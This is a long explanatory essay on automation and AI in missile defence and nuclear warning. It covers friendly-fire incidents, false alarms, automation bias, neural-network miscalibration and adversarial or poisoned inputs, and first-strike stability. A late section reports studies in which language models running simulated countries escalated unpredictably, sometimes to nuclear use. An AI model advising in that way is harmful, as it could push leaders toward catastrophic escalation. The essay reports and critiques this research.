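Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of the aircraft's crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system had sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically with a code, but had received no reply.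 With about a minute to decide, the battery's crew fired, as their rules allowed.

The Patriot software recognised missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably lost power in a way that gave the aircrew no warning. The Patriot battery had no codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air. The British inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

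On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the war, two of which were friendly aircraft. Hawley studied the shootings for the US Army at the request of a general worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation".

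Hawley traced that trust to decisions made years earlier. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and trainers had not taught crews about it. As the Army automated more of the system, the operators' main job became supervising a computer, yet they still trained by repeating routine drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

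The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. But in Iraq, Patriot had to pick out nine missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, and the panel recommended giving operators more control. The automation contributed to three deaths, but the panel also judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth.

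A similar mistake happened in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, even though a person had the final decision. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries the Aegis system, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the first aircraft ejected and survived. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks, but its watch team believed that both were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

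Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. But some faults were not specific to his ship. A senior officer quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that the IFF software problem existed "across the board". The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was protecting. Requiring a captain to approve each shot is a weak safeguard if he sees the same false picture as the computer and doesn't know it is false.

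Friendly fire has also occurred in the war with Iran that began in 2026, but there is no public evidence so far that automation caused it. On 2 March, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)). The shots may have come from a fighter rather than a missile battery on the ground. Rogoway (2026), writing for the military news site TWZ, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three. Rogoway could not confirm this but thought it fitted the damage to one of the jets.

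On 4 December an American F-16 crashed after another American aircraft fired on it. According to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, the pilot ejected and was in good condition, and the investigation is still under way. The Pentagon has since said it will call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

### False warnings of nuclear attack

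On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. ICBM crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), satellite data had not confirmed an attack after six minutes, and officers recognised that the alarm was false.

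Software for simulating an attack had reached the live warning displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes this to routine testing on an overloaded computer system. Investigators never reproduced the exact failure, though people often say that somebody loaded the wrong tape.

On 3 June 1980, the displays showed missiles again after a 46-cent computer chip failed. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages that normally reported zero missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so the displays showed 200 missiles, or 2,000. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started their engines. Officers stopped the alert because different command posts saw different numbers at different times, and the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The same thing happened three days later, and some bomber crews again started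 their engines, according to the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

During one of these alarms, a 3 a.m. telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He was about to call the president when he learned that the warning was false. Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 1980, while the National Security Archive links it to the 1979 test.

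In the best-known Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but real missiles would not have come into their view for several more minutes.

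Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war on his own, because his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he told them. But he had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, whereas the Americans in 1979 and 1980 could check the warning against other sensors. Checking a warning takes time, and a country that plans to launch on warning, firing its missiles before the enemy's warheads land, has only minutes.

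### Why most warnings of a rare attack are false

Almost all of a warning system's alarms can be false even if it classifies almost every launch correctly. A hypothetical system that observes 300 harmless launches a year and mistakes one in a thousand for an attack would raise about 30 false alarms a century. If it also detected every real attack, and these came once a century on average, about 30 of every 31 alarms would be false.

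False alarms a year: 300 × 0.001 = 0.3

Real alarms a year: 0.01

Share of alarms that are real: 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.3) ≈ 3 per cent

In an average century the system would produce 30 false alarms and one real one, because real attacks are rare (they have a low base rate). Harmless launches outnumber attacks by 30,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces many more false alarms than real ones.

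Patriot's record in 2003 shows that even when errors are rare, they can make up a large share of engagements. American batteries mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 friendly flights, or about once in 20,000, but those two mistakes were 18 per cent of their engagements. Many of the flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the error rate for aircraft the radars detected was higher, though still very low. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, even very unlikely failures could kill friendly crews.

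A second sensor helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the invented system gets a second sensor with the same error rate and sounds the alarm only when both sensors report an attack. The table shows how the result depends on how often the second sensor repeats the first one's mistakes.

| Sensors | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
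| One sensor | 0.3 | 3% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 0.0003 | 97% |
| Two, the second repeating one mistake in ten | 0.03 | 25% |
| Two, the second repeating half the mistakes | 0.15 | 6% |

Requiring both sensors to agree means the system misses any attack that either sensor misses. If each sensor independently detects 95 per cent of attacks, the system detects only about 90 per cent.

A radar and an infrared satellite make fairly independent errors because they rely on different physics. Sunlight on a cloud may cause a false alarm from the satellite but not from the radar. Two neural networks trained on the same recordings of past launches are much more likely to make the same errors, even if different companies build them. If the recordings contain nothing like a new type of rocket, both networks may mistake it for a missile, so their agreement would be weak evidence of an attack.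 Showing the same data on more screens adds no independent evidence. In June 1980, several command posts received warnings of an attack that all came from the same faulty equipment.

The figure of one attack a century is only a guess, and the chance of an attack rises in a crisis. Suppose leaders believe there is a 10 per cent chance of attack in the coming month. The hypothetical single sensor would produce about 0.025 false alarms in that month, so an alarm would be real 80 per cent of the time if the leaders' estimate was right. The sensor is no more accurate than before, so all the extra confidence comes from the leaders' beliefs about the enemy. If those beliefs are too pessimistic, leaders will be most ready to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when doing so is most dangerous.

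### How people respond to automated advice

An officer who checks the computer's conclusions is supposed to judge the evidence independently. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that people often fail to do this because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking at other evidence.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how a computer aid affected the decisions of 80 students in a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. All the students knew the gauges were always right. Half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about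 65 per cent of the time.

Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator missed roughly half of the automation failures they could have noticed. All the pilots who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down, although they had said beforehand that such a message alone would not be enough reason to do so. About two thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. The sample was small, but the result is worrying for any plan that relies on an experienced officer to question an alarm.

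Adding a second person may not help much either. In a later experiment by Skitka's group, teams of two were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid had not flagged, and as likely to follow its incorrect recommendations. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow incorrect recommendations, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the study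 provides little direct evidence about trained crews. But it suggests that a short introduction to an AI system could make operators trust it more than they should, as the Army's training did with Patriot.

### What learned systems add

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that older automation, which follows written rules, also often does poorly in situations its programmers did not foresee. Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles are an example, but investigators could read those rules afterwards, which they could not have done with a neural network.

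Many learned classifiers also cannot output "none of these". If engineers train one to sort objects into warheads, decoys and debris, it will divide 100 per cent of the probability among those three categories for any input. It may assign 98 per cent to "warhead" even for an entirely new kind of object. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues made images that looked like noise or abstract patterns to people but that a leading network classified as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but they also have to define "unfamiliar" using the data they have.

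Horowitz and colleagues describe how an enemy can try to cause such errors on purpose, either by feeding a network misleading inputs that it misidentifies with high confidence or by tampering with its training data. In 2019 they wrote that training a network on deceptive examples helped somewhat but that nobody had a full solution. Engineers have since made networks harder to fool, but not immune.

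Fooling a missile defence is much harder than fooling a program that sorts photographs. The attacker has to build a real object that produces the right signals in several sensors at once, usually without access to the defender's software. But keeping the software secret gives only limited protection, because inputs that fool one neural network often fool others trained on similar data.

Even without enemy interference, a neural network's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the objects it rates as 90 per cent likely to be warheads are warheads. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many networks were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 16 percentage points for one network tested on a standard set of photographs. A simple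 rescaling of its outputs cut the gap to just over one point.

That remedy works when new data resemble the data used for the rescaling. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on distorted images and found that calibration generally got worse as the distortion increased. A missile defence's confidence figures could therefore hold up on a test range but be badly wrong in a war, especially if the attacker used new decoys.

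Poor calibration would also lead the software that assigns interceptors to waste them. Suppose a classifier labels 50 objects as warheads with 98 per cent confidence in each. At that rate, one of them should be harmless. If the classifier were right only 80 per cent of the time, ten would be harmless, and the defence would waste at least ten interceptors on them, even if its plan were optimal for the probabilities supplied. An officer who saw the same 98 per cent figures would have no obvious reason to object.

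### When the computer is right and the crew is wrong

People also make mistakes, sometimes when the computer has the correct information. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

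Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Aegis system's recordings showed that it was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The aircraft was also sending a civilian IFF code, but one operator reported a military code. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airliner's departure airfield and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The Navy's inquiry suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had led the crew to see what they expected.

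The system's design made it harder to tell whether the airliner was climbing. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from smaller screens and compare successive numbers. The computers had also given the airliner a new track number, and its old number had gone to an American warplane that was descending. Someone who asked about the old number could have received accurate information about the warplane instead.

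The Vincennes incident is good evidence that people can misread accurate data, but not that the ship would have done better in automatic mode. An aircraft that flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings might have met the conditions for automatic firing even if it was climbing.

Automation can still prevent some errors. Horowitz and colleagues note that it has made airliners and nuclear power stations safer, and argue that it could give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis by processing information faster. But airliners and power stations operate in fairly predictable settings, where nobody is trying to confuse the system. In war, automation may be safest when used for simpler tasks than choosing targets. Software on the Vincennes could have warned the captain that a report of a descending aircraft contradicted the ship's own radar. At Dhahran, it could have prompted the crew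 to restart the computer.

Equipment could also warn its operators more reliably when it fails. After the Tornado shooting, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended changing the aircraft's IFF so that every kind of failure would set off a warning in the cockpit. He also wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a control station after take-off, according to the Ministry of Defence. Neither change requires AI. If the Tornado's crew had known their IFF was not working, they could have followed the existing procedures for flying without it.

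## How missile defence changes the incentive to strike first

False alarms and misread screens are most dangerous when leaders already have a reason to fire first. Critics of missile defence say that it can give them one, even if it is far too weak to stop a full attack. They argue that it might still stop the missiles left over after its owner had struck first.

### A weak shield against a damaged arsenal

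A hypothetical country has 40 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the warhead it aims at. Its rival has 400 warheads and no defence. If the rival launches all of them, the interceptors stop 32 on average, or 8 per cent, and 368 land.

Now suppose the defended country strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of the rival's warheads on the ground. The rival retaliates with the 40 it has left. The interceptors again stop 32, which is now 80 per cent of the attack, so only eight land.

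| | Warheads launched | Stopped | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival strikes first | 400 | 32 (8%) | 368 |
| The defended country strikes first | 40 | 32 (80%) | 8 |
| The same, without interceptors | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The argument is about leaders who have come to believe that war is probably coming and are comparing eight warheads with 368. Any sensible leader would still prefer peace, because eight nuclear warheads could kill millions of people and the chance of stopping all 40 is only about 1 in 7,500.

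A rival's leaders might feel pressure to strike first because a well-protected United States might feel confident enough to start a nuclear attack. A 2025 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American research institute sympathetic to missile defence, describes this worry. Leaving American cities exposed was supposed to reassure Russia and China that the United States would not start such an attack.

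### The fear of being second

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how the fear of being attacked first can feed on itself. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, quotes a line describing the same fear in nuclear war in his memoir for RAND, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008): "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". Schelling concluded that a country can benefit when its enemy's missiles are safe, because the enemy then has less reason to fire them early.

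A simple calculation shows how a defence affects this fear. Let *F* be the damage a country would suffer if it struck first, *S* the damage if its rival struck first, and *q* the chance, in its leaders' judgement, that the rival will attack. Waiting costs *q* × *S* on average, because it costs nothing if the attack never comes. Striking first therefore looks cheaper when:

*q* > *F*/*S*

Suppose, in the example, that *n* warheads destroy a share 1 − e^(−*n*/50) of what a country values. Eight warheads would then destroy 15 per cent, 40 would destroy 55 per cent and 368 would destroy practically everything. Without interceptors, the country's leaders would expect to lose less by striking first only if they put the chance of attack above 55 per cent. With interceptors, that threshold falls to 15 per cent.

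The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Landing after a first strike, without interceptors | Landing, with interceptors | Threshold without | Threshold with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8 | 55% | 15% |
| The first strike destroys 80% of the warheads, not 90% | 80 | 48 | 80% | 62% |
| Decoys cut each interceptor's chance of success to 20% | 40 | 32 | 55% | 47% |
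| 100 of the rival's warheads are on submarines nobody can find | 130 | 98 | 93% | 86% |
| The rival launches everything before the strike arrives | 400 | 368 | 100% | 100% |

The effect of missile defence on the incentive to strike first depends heavily on how many of the rival's warheads would survive the strike. If a hundred are safe at sea, the interceptors hardly matter. Good decoys also remove most of the effect, and physicists' doubts about whether a defence can tell warheads from decoys suggest that a real system might be closer to 20 per cent effective than 80. But a cautious rival will assume that the interceptors work, and the defended country's leaders may believe their own test results.

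The calculation also assumes that leaders care about the difference between losing eight cities and losing 40, and many probably would not. To a president who regards either as the end of the country, *F* and *S* are almost equal and the interceptors change very little. This is a serious weakness in the critics' argument, though a rival's planners would not want to rely on a president thinking this way.

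### The first-strike stability index

In the late 1980s Kent and a RAND colleague, David Thaler, turned this kind of reasoning into a single number. They were trying to settle a dispute about President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, whose supporters said that defences would make the relationship with the Soviet Union more stable. The cost of a nuclear war to each side, in their formula, is:

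*C* = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the other side)

Both kinds of damage are shares between 0 and 1. The last term reflects the assumption that each side also wants to hurt the other, but cares less about that than about protecting itself. If each side loses 70 per cent of what it values, the cost to each is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.79. The index compares the cost of striking first with the cost of going second, for both countries:

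Index = (*C* first ÷ *C* second, United States) × (*C* first ÷ *C* second, Soviet Union)

An index of 1 means that neither side gains anything by striking first, while an index near 0 means that at least one side gains a great deal.

In the invented example, suppose that the defended country can destroy everything its rival values, whoever strikes first. Interceptors then lower the index from about 0.48 to about 0.12. Nearly all of the fall comes from the defended country's side of the formula, because the rival faces ruin in either case and gains little by striking first. With 100 warheads hidden at sea, interceptors lower the index only from 0.91 to 0.83.

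Kent's memoir also describes a larger calculation, which he published with Randall DeValk in 1986. They assumed each superpower had a defence that could stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union struck first with its 5,000 most accurate warheads, 1,200 would get through and leave the United States with 3,800, all of which Soviet defences could stop. If the United States struck first, none of its 1,500 accurate warheads would get through. The Soviet Union could then retaliate with 7,000, of which 3,200 would land. The Soviet Union would therefore escape damage from ballistic missiles, but only if it struck first. Kent called this "conditional survival".

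Kent and Thaler's map of possible defences showed a region of instability in the middle, which the memoir calls a "sinkhole". In that region, the American defence could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent showed the map to a senior official in Reagan's programme, the official pointed near the middle and said that was where they wanted to be.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, considered the balance without defences already robust. They concluded that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode stability. They thought a smaller defence might stop accidental launches and attacks by third countries without eroding stability, but that the first phase of Reagan's plan would probably be too big.

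*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) also found that sending submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their bases raises the index of first-strike stability, because those weapons become harder to destroy. This holds even though such moves can look like preparation for war. Arms cuts can lower the index. The types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the total number.

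Kent deliberately left stress, bad information and misjudged intentions out of the index because he did not think anyone could quantify them. He used it to compare one set of forces with another, not to estimate the chance of war. The index is also fairly high when only one side has a very strong defence, though few people in the other country would call this stable. It is high because the defended side is safe and the other would be devastated, whoever strikes first.

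The index also leaves out the years it takes to build a defence. In *Missile Defense Reimagined*, Deaile (2026) draws on Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of deterrence, to suggest that a rival might attack before the defence was ready because it would never have a better chance. That seems unlikely for Golden Dome. American submarines could still destroy Russia or China, so an attack to stop construction would bring on the destruction it was meant to prevent. In CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, who support the programme, also find such an attack hard to imagine.

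### Satellites as early targets

If a defence relies on satellites, an enemy can attack them before launching any missiles. According to the American Physical Society panel's figures, a constellation of 1,600 space-based interceptors would have only about four within reach of a North Korean launch site at any moment. An attacker could open a gap for its missiles by destroying those few and the next few to arrive, rather than the whole constellation.

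The gap would close within minutes as other satellites moved in, so the attacker would have to open it just before launching. Anyone watching would therefore have good reason to treat an attack on the interceptors as the start of a nuclear war. But an enemy might also attack them in a conventional war, for instance to get conventionally armed missiles through. The defender would have to guess which kind of war it faced while losing part of its defence. Obering (2026) suggests in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* that the satellites could carry their own defences. These might help against a few attacking weapons but would do much less against a nuclear explosion in orbit.

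The interceptors could also attack satellites. A satellite follows a predictable path for weeks, which makes it an easier target than a missile that is still accelerating. In 2008, a US Navy cruiser used a missile-defence interceptor to shoot down a failing American spy satellite. Satellites in low orbit are in more danger than those that watch for nuclear attack, which are much higher up, many of them at about 36,000 kilometres. An interceptor that can gain 4 kilometres a second could in principle reach that height from low orbit, but the trip would take around five hours, and designers have no reason to make a boost-phase interceptor last that long.

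Swope and Dalton accept that space-based interceptors could be used offensively, but say that this is true of any weapon and that use matters more than design. They also point out that in the 1960s the Soviet Union was developing satellites to attack other satellites. These are fair replies to Russian and Chinese complaints about "weaponising" space, but in a crisis each side would still have weapons in orbit that worked best if they fired first.

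Sensors add another danger because satellites often serve several purposes. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, note in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that American early-warning satellites look for both nuclear and conventional attacks and can trigger missile defences. An enemy trying only to weaken the defence against conventional missiles might blind satellites that also warn of nuclear ones, and the United States could reasonably conclude that a first strike was coming.

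During the war in Ukraine, Ukrainian drones have struck Russian early-warning radars and nuclear bomber bases, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. An attack on warning systems evidently does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to think the strikes were preparation for a nuclear attack. It would have had more reason to think so if American missiles had done the same damage.

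### Launching before the warheads land

The rival's simplest response, shown in the last row of the table of assumptions, is to launch on warning. The first strike then hits empty silos, and 368 of the rival's 400 warheads land even if the interceptors work as designed. An enemy's missile defences make launching on warning more attractive because a rival that absorbs the first strike before retaliating can expect to land only eight warheads, compared with 40 if the enemy had no defences.

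If a country plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, a false alarm could start a war. Russia and the United States both keep missiles ready to fire within minutes. France does not have a launch-on-warning policy, according to SIPRI. China and India have usually stored their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover a mistake. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving part of its force towards launch on warning. American missile defences are unlikely to be the only reason, since accurate conventional missiles also threaten Chinese silos.

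Missile defence can also cause false alarms. A rocket carrying satellites looks much like a missile during the first minutes of flight, and launching a constellation of missile-defence satellites takes many rockets. In 2021 China also tested a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down on a target, so a rocket heading for orbit is no longer obviously harmless. Interceptors fired from Alaska at a North Korean warhead would climb towards north-east Asia, and Russian officers would have to decide quickly what they were. Advance notice of space launches is easy to give and would help prevent false alarms from these launches, but nobody can give much notice of an interception.

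A government that doubts its leaders would survive a first strike might go further than launch on warning. It might allow officers to fire without orders from the top (pre-delegation), or build a machine to pass on the order. The Soviet Union developed such a machine, Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the general staff, it would authorise local commanders to launch and would send up rockets to broadcast the order. Accounts differ on whether it was ever fully in service.

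### Where AI comes in

In the invented example, the interceptors lowered the chance of attack above which striking first looked safer than waiting, from 55 per cent to 15. AI could change the leaders' estimate of the chance of attack. Suppose they put it at 10 per cent, then raise it to 20 because of an AI intelligence system's output. A first strike would now look safer, unless they had no interceptors or the rival had submarines safely at sea.

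Chernavskikh and Palayer doubt that AI will be good at this kind of estimate. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys the laws of physics. Predicting whether a foreign leader means to attack is harder, because there are few past cases to learn from and the leader may be bluffing. They also warn that a system's phrasing and layout can push leaders towards a conclusion even if it recommends nothing, and that leaders may be unable to find out how an opaque system reached its answer.

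Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that countries mean different things by deterrence. Russian strategists put more weight on coercion and on deliberately raising the stakes early. A program built on Western assumptions might quickly misclassify a Russian signal as preparation for an attack, even if it was working as designed. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and Zatsepina makes no claim about what Russia has built.

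Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that if AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they have had time to think about nuclear weapons. They might therefore adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation in advance. But Horowitz also says that quicker detection could give leaders more time, and that both armed forces and leaders have reasons not to automate warning, since armed forces want weapons that work and leaders dislike having their choices restricted.

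Horowitz concludes that governments confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. If that is right, a missile defence that undermines a rival's confidence could lead the rival to automate more. Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any direct evidence yet, because militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems.

Researchers have looked for evidence by putting language models in simulated crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country. Each simulated day, the models chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts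 in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that models may escalate more than people because of biases in their training data, or because the models do not feel the moral weight of using nuclear weapons. Nobody could tell from the models' outputs which explanation is right.

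Two papers extend this work to more recent models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested frontier models in simulated nuclear crises and found sophisticated reasoning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) uses a wider range of scenarios, covering escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Testing restraint as well as escalation is an improvement, because a model that escalates in a war game might still give sound advice on a treaty.

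These experiments are weak evidence of what a president would do. A model playing a head of state may behave like a character in a war story, and it loses nothing if the simulated world ends. A real adviser would also face people who could argue back. The models of 2024 are far behind today's, so their exact rates of escalation are out of date. Their sensitivity to small changes in the scenario is more worrying, because an adviser whose view of the enemy depends on the wording of a question could easily move an estimate from 10 per cent to 20. Neither of the 2024 experiments varied missile defences. Running the same crisis with and without a shield would cost little and would show whether models respond to it as Schelling's argument predicts.

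### The case that defence steadies a crisis

Supporters of missile defence start from a different kind of attack. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) imagines an enemy that is losing a conventional war and fires a handful of nuclear missiles at the United States or an ally, hoping Washington will negotiate instead of risking worse. Peters argues that a good defence would force the enemy to "go big" to achieve the same effect. Because that would invite massive retaliation, the enemy would probably not fire at all.

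In the invented example, the country could fire four interceptors at each of four warheads and still have 24 left. If misses are independent, it would stop all four warheads about 99 times in 100. To land four on average, the enemy would have to send about 29, too many to be mistaken for a limited warning.

But the same arithmetic worries the critics. Forty interceptors do well against a few warheads, whether those are a deliberate small attack or what remains of an arsenal that the defended country has just struck. Unlike Peters's argument, the critics' therefore assumes that the defended country can destroy most of its rival's weapons on the ground.

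Peters replies that the United States could have carried out a devastating first strike on the Soviet Union for about 15 years after the Cold War began, but did not. It also did not attack China in the early 1960s, when China was close to getting a bomb. This is evidence that an advantage does not make leaders reckless. It is weaker evidence of what they would do in a crisis if they believed an attack on their country was hours away, because American leaders rarely believed that. It also does not show how frightened the weaker side was.

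The supporters' proposals also make the critics' condition easier to meet. Peters wants the United States to have more kinds of nuclear weapon as well as more defences. Obering, a retired general who once ran the Missile Defense Agency, lists among Golden Dome's components a "left-of-launch" element that could pre-empt an attack before launch, including by cyber or electronic means. Each proposal has a defensive purpose, but a rival's planners would see the two together as giving the United States both halves of the example, a way to destroy or disable missiles on the ground and a way to stop the rest. Peters accepts something close to this, concluding that a country with a secure second strike and first-strike superiority may look highly threatening to weaker ones.

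Protection for leaders is easier to justify. A president who expects to be dead in ten minutes has to decide at once whether to retaliate. If interceptors could probably stop the first few warheads aimed at Washington and the main command posts, the president could wait to see whether the attack was real. That would reduce the defending side's pressure to launch on warning. Short-range interceptors around a capital would be enough, and they could not stop retaliation against other cities. Golden Dome's first stage, which prioritises defence against decapitation strikes, could have this effect if the programme stopped there.

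Peters also argues that Russia and China together might be able to destroy American forces that neither could destroy alone, so the United States may need defences to keep its second strike secure. This argument is sound for defences around missile fields, bomber bases and command posts. It is much weaker for defences covering the whole country, since submarines at sea do not need interceptors and cities are not part of the retaliatory force.

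Part of the disagreement is about what Golden Dome will be. In a discussion published as CSIS's *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025), Tom Karako predicted that it would be far more limited than critics fear, and called it stabilising. Heather Williams, who runs the institute's nuclear programme, said she did not know, because so little information was available. But even a limited defence, such as the 40 interceptors in the example, can be either dangerous or almost irrelevant, depending on how many of the rival's warheads survive.

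Russia is relatively safe from a first strike backed by missile defence. Obering cites an estimate that it has 330 ICBMs and 192 missiles on submarines. If only a quarter of the submarine missiles survived an attack, 48 would remain, most of them carrying several warheads, and the United States now has 44 interceptors in service. Obering also cites a count of about 460 Chinese ICBMs, but China keeps fewer missiles at sea, so its ability to retaliate depends more on whether its missiles in silos and on trucks would survive.

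North Korea most closely resembles the rival in the example. The Defense Intelligence Agency expects it to have 50 ICBMs by 2035, while current American plans would raise the number of ground-based interceptors to 64. The case for defence is also strongest against North Korea, because it is the country most likely to try a small coercive strike and least able to launch a large one. In a crisis, though, its leaders would have to consider that even a partly successful American attack could leave them with too few missiles to get through American defences. They would therefore have a strong reason to fire early, partly because of missile defence.

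## Whether missile defence drives arms races

A state that doubts its missiles would get through an enemy's defences might fire them early in a crisis, but it can also build more missiles years beforehand. Critics of missile defence have argued since the 1960s that rivals will respond by building more, leaving both sides poorer but no safer. The critics are mostly right about the costs, but the evidence on why governments build weapons is much more mixed.

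### The number that must arrive

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, gave the best-known version of the argument that missile defence drives arms races in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that whenever one superpower built up its nuclear forces, offensive or defensive, the other would necessarily react, whatever the two intended. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reprints the passage in which he said this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels an arms race. McNamara predicted that a heavy nationwide American defence would leave the Soviets "strongly motivated" to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *18 September 1967* (1967).

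The reasoning starts from the number of warheads that must reach their targets, which matters more to a country that relies on retaliation than the number it owns. McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) put the American requirement at 400 delivered weapons, enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry.

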